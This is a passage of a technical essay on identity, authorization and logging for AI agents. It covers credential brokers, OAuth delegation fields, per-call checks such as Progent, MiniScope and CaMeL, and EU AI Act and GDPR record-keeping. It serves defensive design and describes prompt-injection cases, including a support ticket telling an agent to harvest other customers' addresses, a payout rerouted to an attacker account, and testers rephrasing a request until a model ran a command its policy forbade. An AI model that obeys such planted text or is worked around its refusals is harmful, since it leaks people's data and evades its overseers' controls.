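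Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and harm, up to a maximum of 25. They estimated that a broker lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions rather than measurements, though the order seems right. If Crane had kept his Railway token in a broker, the agent at PocketOS could not have come across it in an unrelated file. But if he had also given the agent a Railway connection to manage domains, the broker would have attached the same unrestricted token to a request to delete the volume. A broker would not have stopped the Supabase ticket attack either, because the attack did not depend on the assistant seeing the key it was using.

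Bu (2026), in a message to the IETF working group's mailing list, suggests giving the program that uses the credentials its own narrow policy. The program could then refuse a request even if an injected instruction had misled the model. For PocketOS, the program could be a broker that attached the token to requests about domains and rejected all others. This would impose a limit that Railway's dashboard tokens lacked.

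### A demonstration on a production server

Okta, which sells identity management, has combined token exchange with a broker in its own products. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server. The analyst signed in, and the agent exchanged her sign-in for a token that identified both her and the agent. A gateway checked the token against the company's policy and opened a connection with a certificate made for that session. The agent never held a readable credential, and no other route led to the server. Getting from the browser to the server took 37 seconds.

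The most informative test involved a limit on which commands the agent could run. When testers asked the agent to read the server's password file, the model refused. They then asked it to examine a running program's memory, which sounds like normal investigative work. After a few attempts the model issued the command, but the server blocked it because the policy didn't allow it.

Okta's log contained seven linked events, from the analyst's sign-in to the agent's arrival on the server, and each identified the analyst. Okta argues that a company can get a linked record like this only if the same supplier handles both sign-in and server access. Okta sells both, so it has an interest in making this argument. But matching separate logs is difficult, as the investigator found when she tried to match the database's log with Bedrock's. A shared identifier would also solve this problem, even if the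 suppliers were different.

This was one planned demonstration on Okta's own equipment, so it provides little evidence of how the product performs in a large company with hundreds of agents and a backlog of exceptions.

Microsoft similarly advises its customers to give each agent a dedicated identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The identity should last as long as the agent does, while extra permissions should expire when a task ends. In one failure Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than necessary instead of redesigning the role. Permissions that look modest separately can also be dangerous together, when one agent can reach email, files, tickets and code.

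Microsoft observes that investigations can stall even when the logs exist, because nobody decided in advance whether the agent was acting under its own identity or a user's. AWS had at least made that decision for Kiro.

### What kind of identity an agent needs

People who work on agent identity describe the problem in ways that sound incompatible. Okta says companies can govern agents' access with the tools they already use for administrators' powerful accounts, which grant access for a single session and record what happens. It says the identity has to change, to a pair made up of a human and an agent. Kasselman and colleagues say agents are workloads, meaning running programs like any others, and should use the existing standards for workloads. SC Media says agents need identity features that API keys can't provide, including a record of who delegated each action. In *WIMSE Applicability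 for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) of Huawei want agents to have independent identities but would build these on the same workload standards.

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Okta and Kasselman and colleagues both object to shared accounts with permanent passwords, although Okta's title seems to contradict the claim that agents are workloads. One of Kasselman's co-authors works at Okta. SC Media mainly criticizes API keys and describes OAuth as closer to what agents need. A short-lived, narrowly scoped delegation token would meet most of SC Media's demands, but not its demand for immediate withdrawal of access.

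Proposals still differ on where the token should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the "client_id" field, which identifies the program that requested the token, and Okta's demonstration does much the same. Jones and colleagues provide the "act" field instead. McGuinness (2026), in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the two fields mean different things and that companies are using their own conventions because they lack a common one. In his scheme, "client_id" identifies the registered software, "sub" the person who gave authority, and "act" whoever is using that authority.

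The distinction matters when one piece of software runs many agents. Suppose the broadband company runs a support agent, a billing agent and a sales agent in one harness. If it has registered the harness once, all three have the same "client_id", and people reading a log that relies on that field can't tell them apart. The company could register each agent separately, but that gets harder if the harness creates agents that last only a few minutes.

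McGuinness also proposes that the token include the type of entity that is acting. The best argument for treating agents as a special case is that a service could then tell them from other programs and apply a delay like Railway's 48 hours to agents alone, or require a second approval for their requests.

A label in an existing token would be enough for this, so the case for a new class of identity looks weak. Older systems would also take years to accept one. Kasselman and colleagues are probably right to build on what companies already have, but McGuinness's separate field for the agent is the better design wherever several agents share one harness.

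### What such a token can't establish

A scope specifies an operation but not its purpose. An employee who wants to count old tariffs and one who wants to take the customer list to a competitor need the same "customers:read". Similarly, a transaction token can fix the amount of a refund without showing whether the customer deserved one. Kasselman and colleagues recognise that an agent starts from a task in ordinary language, which they call its mission, but their draft does not cover how to translate that mission into permissions.

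Some agents also work when no user is present. Okta's token could exist only because the analyst had just signed in, but the support agent works through tickets overnight. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens after the user has left. If the harness used Dana's refresh token, the log would show "support-agent for dana.reyes" beside hundreds of actions she knew nothing about, and those actions might continue after she changed jobs. The log would be more accurate if the agent used its own identity overnight, because it would show that no employee had requested the actions. That identity should have narrower permissions, with a separate record of who is responsible for the agent.

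Many older systems accept only a username and password. For these systems, Kasselman and colleagues let an agent exchange its modern credential for an older kind. A gateway could check the token that identifies Dana and the agent, log both names, and then sign in to the old database as svc-support. The database's own log would still show only svc-support, so an investigator would have to match its entries with the gateway's by time. The gateway's record is complete only if nothing can reach the database another way, and the nightly program still can.

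The authorisation server signs the token, which proves that the server issued it and that nobody has changed it since. If Dana approved the request with a key stored on her phone, that also proves somebody used her phone. Neither proves what she meant, because she might have accepted a request to "read customer records" when she wanted a number and this seemed to be the way to get it. The signed delegation files that Dalugoda proposes have the same limit, although they do include a sentence describing the task. To find out what Dana wanted, the investigator has to read the message she typed or ask her.

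## Checking each tool call against the task: Progent, MiniScope, CaMeL and later designs

A token that names both Dana Reyes and the support agent still lets the agent read every customer's record if its scope is "customers:read". To block the read of 4,812 rows, a program has to compare each tool call and its arguments with the task. Researchers have built several such checks, which stop most prompt injections in tests. But the checks also interrupt legitimate work, and they are poor at catching calls that are harmless individually but reveal too much together.

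### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. Programmers often do this in an instruction file, a plain-text file that a coding agent loads when it starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code also has permission rules, including "deny" rules that block a command before it runs, regardless of the model's output.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each security rule in them. It had none for 84 to 96% of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. Yan treats the strictest estimate, 95.6%, as the main result. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because permission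 rules match commands and file paths and can't recognise a secret inside a file. Other rules depend on circumstances. If a programmer wants the agent to publish a package only when preparing a release, a deny rule won't work because it would also block publishing for the release.

The share of rules that go unenforced may be lower than 96%, since a team may have written its own checks. But Yan counted any existing control as a match without checking whether it was switched on, which could make the true share higher. The method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the files came from recent, little-known projects. Yan's most useful suggestion is that coding agents should show, beside each written rule, whether a control enforces it.

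Instructions do influence agents. Yan cites a test in which an agent never acted outside its scope when its prompt stated that scope, but did so in 17.1% of cases once the researchers removed the statement. However, the model has to interpret the statement, and the same model reads the attacker's text.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a 278-word rules file with a gate, a program that sits between the agent and a service and blocks forbidden requests. Agents behind the gate attempted something forbidden in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without the gate, agents given a neutral file got forbidden requests through to the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused three of them. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file helped. A mistake in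 the test script also kept the gate on whenever an agent with the rules file used the service, so the study doesn't show what those agents would have done without the gate.

The file had an unplanned effect on ordinary work because two of its rules conflicted on some tasks. One called for a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task, but OpenAI's Codex CLI added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

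### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

Many developers build their harness from a ready-made framework, so a check inside the framework would protect many agents at once. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none checks by default whether the values the model passes to those tools are permitted.

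Before running a tool call, an agent framework confirms that the tool exists and typically that the arguments are in the right format. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain ran a call that changed the bank account receiving the shop's income to "acct_ATTACKER_999", which is in the right format. The finding applies to default behavior, since developers can add their own checks and a restricted Stripe key limits which operations an agent can perform.

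Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, compares the account with a list that the company wrote in advance and caps the size of payments. None of 48 prepared attempts to get past it succeeded. Persuasive text can't fool a check written in ordinary code, but the code can still have bugs. An earlier version let through one of the 48 attempts, in which the amount was the special value "not a number". This value isn't greater than anything, so a program that only rejects amounts greater than a limit will accept it.

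A fixed list suits a shop's bank account, which rarely changes. It doesn't suit svc-support, because the right customer is different for every ticket.

### Progent: rules about tools and arguments

Suppose Dana types "Answer ticket 31". The ticket system lists customer 20417 as the sender. The ticket contains a question about why the latest bill went up, followed by an instruction for the agent to collect other customers' addresses and include them in the reply.

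Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every call against a list of rules, each of which names a tool and the argument values it accepts. For this task the list might be:

```
allow get_ticket       when { ticket_id == 31 }
allow get_customer     when { customer_id == 20417 }
allow reply_to_ticket  when { ticket_id == 31 }
```

The rule for get_customer limits svc-support to the customer who sent the ticket. A request for customer 20418, or for the whole table, matches no rule, so Progent blocks it and sends the agent an error message with an instruction to continue the task.

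The rule works only if the agent has a tool that takes a customer number. If its only tool runs any database query the model writes, the rule would have to check the text of the query, which is much easier to get wrong. The number also has to come from the ticket system's record of who sent the ticket. If a model copied it from the ticket's text, an attacker could write in another customer's number.

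Progent lets a company write permanent rules by hand, and nothing added later can override them. A language model writes the rules for each task. It bases the first list on the user's request and the available tools, before the agent has read anything else. The request gives the ticket number but doesn't identify the customer. Once the agent has read the ticket, the model can propose a new list.

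The ticket might influence that proposal, so Progent passes it to a solver, a program that works out whether the new list would allow any call that the old one blocked. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, the new list takes effect automatically only when

`A(new) ⊆ A(old)`

which means that the change removes permissions or leaves them as they were. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement".

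For ticket 31, adding customer 20417 and adding every customer are both expansions. The solver can determine that both need approval, but not which one should be approved. The model could avoid the approval by allowing any customer at the start and narrowing the rule later, but nothing would stop a wide read if it failed to narrow the rule.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model, because the injection that corrupts a call could corrupt the policy too. This is good advice for a support desk and easy to follow, since ordinary code in the harness can fill the customer number into a fixed template when it opens the ticket. A model that writes rules is more useful for Dana's other requests, because she can ask for anything and nobody could prepare a template for each request.

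### How well Progent did in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated tasks with planted injections. GPT-4o wrote the rules in every test and acted as the agent in every row of the table except the last.

| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
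| AgentDojo, keeping the first list of rules throughout | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |

They report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with at most a marginal loss.

The approval step did not contribute to the main results, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's findings therefore had no effect, and the low figures show that GPT-4o seldom wrote a dangerous rule, even when it had just read an injected instruction. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded, although a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a busy employee.

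Most of the attacks that still worked on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as an injection that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. In the support case, the rule for reply_to_ticket restricts which ticket the agent answers but not what it writes.

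### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient set of permissions

MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) selects permissions that cover the whole plan an agent proposes, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026). It then handles the agent's requests itself, so the agent never holds a reusable credential.

Nobody has to write rules for each task, because MiniScope uses the OAuth scopes that services already define. It takes account of which scopes contain others, as permission to manage tickets would contain permission to read them. Often several sets of scopes would cover the same plan. MiniScope chooses among them by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. In a simple version, each scope s has a cost c_s, and x_s is 1 if the program includes it and 0 if it doesn't:

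`minimise Σ c_s · x_s, so that every call in the plan has a scope that permits it`

The plan for ticket 31 is to read the ticket, read the customer's record and reply. With invented scopes and costs, the choices might be:

| Scopes | Cost |
|---|---|
| tickets:read, tickets:reply, customers:read | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| tickets:manage, customers:read | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| support:admin | 10 |

The program picks the set of scopes that grants the least access. An injected instruction then couldn't make the agent delete tickets or issue refunds, but it could still make the agent read every customer's record and put their addresses in the reply. MiniScope can't prevent this because it can only choose among the scopes a service offers, and customers:read covers every customer.

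*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. Suppose a customer's tariff appears in both the customer table and the billing system. Permission to read the customer table also exposes addresses, and permission to read the billing system also exposes payment history. Neither permission contains the other, so the rule of least privilege doesn't settle which to grant. The choice then depends on the costs assigned to each permission, and whoever assigned them may never have thought about this case.

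Leaving the choice to the agent would be worse. Agents often choose badly even when one tool is clearly more powerful than another, as in the test that Parkinson and colleagues cite. ToolPrivBench, which tests for the same tendency, ranks tools by five levels of privilege and excludes scenarios in which the difference was ambiguous. Its results therefore can't show how agents would handle a choice like the one between addresses and payment history.

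### CaMeL: a plan that the ticket can't change

Progent and MiniScope let the model that reads the ticket decide what to do next, but limit what it can do. CaMeL doesn't let that model decide what to do next. Debenedetti and colleagues published the design in 2025, and Supabase recommends it to some of its customers.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, describes how it divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no way to send instructions back to the planner. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For Dana's request the program might be:

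```
ticket   = get_ticket(31)
customer = get_customer(ticket.customer_id)
question = quarantined_model("What is the question?", ticket.text)
answer   = quarantined_model("Answer it", question, customer.bills)
reply_to_ticket(31, answer)
```

The injected instruction can't add a step that fetches other customers, because the planner finished the program before anyone opened the ticket. It can still affect the values the program uses. If the program had used the quarantined model to extract the customer number from the ticket's text, the attacker could have supplied a different number.

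CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to policies, which are Python functions that developers have to write and that return "allow" or "deny". One policy might accept a customer number only if it came from the ticket system's own record. Another might allow a customer's bills to be sent only to that customer.

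CaMeL is the best of the three designs for ticket 31 because it can restrict where information goes as well as which tools the agent uses. It is less suitable when the steps depend on what the agent reads. Shi and colleagues' main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. CaMeL's planner can't read the email, so it can't write out the steps. Progent handles this by adding permissions after the agent has read the list, but adding them requires an approval.

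Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal structure and affects how well the agent completes tasks, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because several Python features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper proposes a smaller language designed for security.

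Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL depends on tools with clear meanings. A policy can refer to get_customer, but some agents work by clicking on a screen, and a policy about clicks at certain coordinates would make no sense.

CapScope, a newer system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), limits the agent's permissions for the whole task before the repository's untrusted contents are available. The agent can then choose its own calls within those limits, and any sub-agent can receive only part of the agent's authority.

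### False denials

A check's effect on ordinary work matters as much as its effect on attackers, because a check that blocked everything would stop every attack. The most detailed figures come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), written by an employee of Silverfort, which sells identity security. In this design, a model turns the user's request into an "intent graph" that lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request already determines, and any steps that must come before others. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph, which takes a median of 5.7 microseconds.

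Shavit applied the audit to recorded AgentDojo runs by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An ordinary task counts as interrupted if the audit flagged at least one of its calls.

| Audit | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps | 3.3% | 40% |
| Tools and arguments, with simple lookups exempt | 4.3% | 27.6% |
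| The same, with a second model reviewing flagged calls | 4.3% | 21.1% |

Shavit also reports that the version that exempts lookups blocks only 8.8% of ordinary tasks outright. But the audit flags some calls without blocking them, and the attack figures assume that flagged calls don't go through either, so the fair comparison is with the 27.6%. Even with the second model's help, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would have to deal with about 211 interruptions.

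A much simpler defence, the tool filter included in AgentDojo, performed almost as well. A model picks the tools for a task in advance, and the filter removes the rest. In Shavit's comparison, it reduced successful attacks to 6.5% without making the agent fail more ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues found that the same filter performed worse, because it either removes a tool that the agent turns out to need or leaves that tool unrestricted. The filter would not stop the attack in ticket 31, because the attack needs only get_customer and reply_to_ticket, which the task also needs.

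The exemption for lookups would cause the same problem. Shavit reasons that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, which is sensible for a personal assistant that reads its user's own calendar. But svc-support's database holds thousands of people's records, and the attacker can extract them through the reply that the task requires. If the company classed get_customer as a simple lookup, the attack would probably succeed.

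All these results come from replaying old runs, so the agent could not look for another route after a refusal. When Shavit ran a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the audit. Companies that use the best models may therefore gain less protection against these particular injections than the table suggests. But many high-volume agents run on cheaper models. Across the 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports on, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, against 18.9% for the flagships. Checking a tool call's arguments can also catch an agent's own mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

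### Approval fatigue

When a check refuses a call that the task needs, a person or a program has to decide whether to allow it anyway. If this happens often, people stop reading the requests. This may have happened to the users who approved nearly all of their coding agent's permission prompts.

Progent reduces the number of requests by asking only about expansions, which made up 6% of the changes to its rules on AgentDojo. But this is a share of changes, not of tasks. If the model proposes five changes in a task and each has an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, the chance that the user gets at least one request is

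`1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27%`

AgentDojo's runs are only three to five calls long, according to Shavit, so an agent that works for hours could ask much more often.

Shavit passes flagged calls to a second model instead. To keep injected text away from this model, Shavit gives it the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text that the tools returned. The model approved none of the more than 200 harmful calls that were flagged, but only 22 to 25% of the legitimate ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model used as a check can itself be a target for injection if it processes untrusted text. Shavit's reviewer has some exposure, because an agent may copy an attacker's words into the arguments of a call.

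The wording of requests probably matters as well as their number. Dana can easily judge "Ticket 31 is from customer 20417. Read customer 20418 as well?" but would have little basis for answering "Allow get_customer?"

### Where to put the check

A check can sit anywhere between the model and the data. Placing it closer to the model lets it use more information about the task but makes it easier to bypass.

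| Place | What it can take into account | How a call could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole conversation | The model doesn't follow them |
| Code inside the harness | The task, the tool and its arguments | The agent runs a script that makes the request directly |
| A proxy between the harness and its tools | The tool and its arguments, and the task if the harness passes it on | The agent uses a built-in tool that doesn't go through the proxy |
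| The operating system or network | Files, programs and web requests | The agent misuses a program or address that it needs for its work |
| The database | The account and the rows requested | The agent finds credentials for a more powerful account |

Progent can run inside the harness or as a proxy. Shi and colleagues say the proxy requires no changes to the agent's code but can't protect tools built into the agent. Mellafe Zuvic thinks it doesn't matter where the check runs, as long as every call with real effects passes through it. That condition is hard to meet for a coding agent with a terminal, because a single permitted tool that runs commands can do almost anything.

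Checks further from the model cover such routes but often lack the information to judge them. An operating system can detect that a program opened a connection to the database, but not that the agent was supposed to be answering ticket 31. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a compromise for agents that use a web browser. A system called ceLLMate checks the web requests that result from clicks, rather than the clicks themselves, using information from the website's developers about what each request does.

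For svc-support, the company could combine the harness's information about the current ticket with enforcement in the database. The harness could use the ticket to request a token that names customer 20417 as well as Dana and the agent. A row-level policy in the database would then return only that customer's record, even if a bug in the harness let a wider query through. The customer number has to be in the signed token rather than the query, because an injected instruction could change a query that the model writes.

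### Permitted calls that reveal too much together

Suppose the company goes further and lets the agent only count customers, never read their records. Somebody asks how many customers in Mill Lane are on the old tariff, and the answer is 12. They then ask for the count without number 14, and the answer is 11. They now know that the household at number 14 is on the old tariff, although no call returned a customer's record and every call was within the rules.

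A limit of one customer per ticket has a similar weakness. An agent that answers tickets from 4,812 different customers over a year will read 4,812 records, each for a good reason. If it saves what it learns to its long-term memory, the memory becomes a copy of the table. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation "aggregation bounds" and identify their absence as one of the main gaps in existing designs.

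*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping an agent's permissions minimal over its whole life. The rule that lets svc-support read customer 20417 was right while ticket 31 was open, but it should disappear when the agent closes the ticket. A check at the time of the original call also can't prevent two problems that Zhou and Zhang describe. A saved result can outlast the permission to read its source, and a queued message may go out after somebody has withdrawn the approval for it.

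A check needs a record of earlier calls to catch dangerous combinations. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history and a budget for each session and refuses prohibited combinations. This works only if someone has listed the dangerous combinations and the system decides on requests one at a time, because two requests approved at the same moment could each look safe without the other.

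Parkinson and colleagues include a similar idea in their proposal for elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within an outer boundary that its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and repeated requests increase the amount used. The model that plans the agent's work has access to these amounts, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or return a permission early. If the budget runs out, the extra permissions lapse and the owner gets a single combined request instead of a stream of prompts.

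The price also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues suggest forbidding any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, the same kind of combination that Willison warned about. If φ is the share of these three that the session has already involved, the price is multiplied by

`s = 1 / (1 − φ)`

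Ticket 31 would use up the allowance quickly:

| Step | φ | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the ticket, which is untrusted text | 1/3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| It reads the customer's bills, which are sensitive | 2/3 | Multiplied by 3 |
| It asks to send the reply | 1 | Refused at any price |

This would stop the attack, but also stop the agent from answering any customer's question about a bill. The agent couldn't avoid the limit by giving up its permission to read bills, because the session counts as having involved sensitive data until the harness discards the agent's whole context. It couldn't pass the reply to a sub-agent either, since sub-agents inherit the session's history.

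The company could have an employee send each reply, but that would bring back the approvals the design is meant to reduce. Or it could make an exception for replies that contain only the recipient's own data. To apply that exception safely, it would need to know where every piece of information in the reply came from, which CaMeL's labels are meant to record.

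## What law and official guidance require to be recorded: the EU AI Act and the NIST agent identity project

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to save their agents' prompts. In the European Union, however, the AI Act will require logs for certain uses of AI, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits what a company may keep about people. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is still developing voluntary guidance on how organisations should identify agents and record their actions.

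### Who must keep logs under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking exams. The classification depends on a system's purpose, not its account's permissions. The coding agents at Amazon and PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk, although each could delete a live system.

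The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, who develops it and sells it or puts it into service, and its deployer, who uses it. Three provisions cover logs.

| Provision | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
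| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

A company that builds an agent for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer. The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, though other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Microsoft's Purview keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which would fall just short, since six months is at least 181 days.

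The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer in a law called the Omnibus. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

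### Whether the Act requires a prompt record

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or reasoning. It defines the events to log by their purpose, which is to help people:

- identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially;
- monitor the system after it goes on the market, which is the provider's job;
- monitor it in use, which is the deployer's job.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify that input data must be logged. It requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which a company might achieve without saving prompts.

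Suppose the broadband company operates in Ireland and builds an agent to rank job applicants. Recruitment is in Annex III. The Act has an exception for minor tasks, such as putting files in order, but the exception isn't available for systems that profile people, as a ranking of applicants almost certainly does. The agent might write log entries like this one:

`2028-02-14 10:21:05   rank-agent v3.2   vacancy 118   application 5521   score 41   reviewer m.keane`

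With entries like this, the company can check whether scores changed after an update or whether a reviewer ever disagrees with the agent. It can also find the application and, if every prompt consists of a fixed template and one application, reconstruct the prompt from the version number and the stored file. An investigator could still find a hidden instruction in a CV, as in David C's example. The entry is probably enough, provided the company keeps the template and the application unchanged.

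A log entry without the prompt is probably not enough to satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act if the agent chooses what to read. For example, it might open a candidate's website, find an old news story and lower the candidate's score. The entry would mention neither page, and the website may have changed by the time anyone looks. To make the score traceable, the company would have to log what the agent read, with copies of anything that might change, which is most of the prompt. Complying without a prompt record therefore gets harder as an agent is given more freedom.

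The case that the law requires a record of the model's reasoning is much weaker. Suppliers such as OpenAI withhold their models' full reasoning, so a duty to log it would exclude those models from every high-risk use. Legislators would surely have said so if they had intended to exclude them. No court has settled either question, because the duties haven't begun.

Article 86 gives the company a practical reason to keep more records. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards, as well as trace them. The criteria, the score for each and the passages of her application that the agent used would help a rejected applicant more than "score 41" alone. The company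 can have the agent include these in its output, which is safer than searching the agent's reasoning for an explanation later.

### The support agent

Answering support tickets isn't in Annex III, so Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't apply to svc-support. The company must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act doesn't require the company to be able to explain why the agent read 4,812 customer records.

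The agent would become a high-risk system, without any change to its account, if the company began using it to assess customers' credit before offering them a payment plan, or to rate the performance of its support staff. The company would also become the system's provider, even if it had bought the agent from someone else to answer tickets. An inventory that lists each agent's permissions but not its uses would not show this change.

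### Complete logs and the GDPR

Two of the GDPR's principles conflict with logging everything. Data minimisation limits a company to processing the personal data necessary for its purpose, and storage limitation allows it to keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Both apply to prompts, which can contain personal data. For example, a customer may explain in a ticket that she paid late because she was in hospital, and a CV may reveal a disability or a trade union post.

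The conflict is mildest where the AI Act requires a log. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, which clearly justifies keeping the ranking agent's required log for the first six months. After that, the company needs another reason to keep it, such as the possibility that a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim.

The company has no such obligation to keep the support agent's log, so it would most likely rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that requires it to weigh its need for the data against the customers' interests. A full record of the support agent's prompts is therefore harder to justify than one for an agent whose logs the AI Act requires.

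But the GDPR also gives the company a reason to keep that record. After a breach of personal data, a company generally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator, and must give the approximate number of people affected where possible. If a ticket had tricked svc-support into reading the customer table, the database's log would show that it had read the records of 4,812 customers. The prompt record might show that the agent had put only three addresses in its reply. Without that record, the company might have to treat all 4,812 customers as affected.

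Both laws allow a company to keep a complete log for a short time and a sparse one afterwards. Storing prompts apart from the main log makes this easier, because the company can delete the text and keep the identifiers. It should also record a purpose and a deletion date for each kind of record. For example, it might keep support prompts for 90 days unless somebody complains, and the ranking agent's log until the deadline for claims has passed. It should keep source documents as long as the log entries that depend on them, since an entry about application 5521 is of little use once the application has been deleted.

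The agent's long-term memory needs deletion dates too. Shah and Kathrotia would keep a conversation for as long as any note drawn from it exists, but under the GDPR, deleting both on the same day would often make more sense. If the log uses a hash chain, the personal text should stay outside the chained records so that deleting it doesn't break the chain.

People can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and this may include prompts. A company that saves every prompt therefore needs a way to find one customer's text. The task identifier helps only if the company can look up which tasks involved that customer.

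### NIST's questions

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The February draft is a concept paper consisting largely of questions for the public to answer by 2 April.

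Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether its permissions could change as its circumstances do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether its user may see the result. The two counts that revealed one Mill Lane household's tariff are a small example of that problem.

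The standards they are considering include Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies in one graph and can update the policies in response to events. Such a rule could give svc-support access to customer 20417 when ticket 31 opened and remove it when the ticket closed. Another standard, SCIM, automates the creation and removal of accounts, which would help with agents that remain after their owner leaves the job.

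On logging, Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents record "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The system that receives a call can verify the action, but nobody can verify an agent's intent in the same way. A tamper-proof statement of intent can still be false, as can the descriptions in Dalugoda's signed files.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's comments to NIST call for durable logs that clearly separate "human intent and agent execution". Logs can record both fairly well, intent as the words the person typed and execution as the calls the agent made. How the model got from one to the other remains uncertain.

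Booth and colleagues also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny them later, known as non-repudiation. In the svc-support case, proof that Dana Reyes asked for a customer count would not show that she authorised reading 4,812 records.

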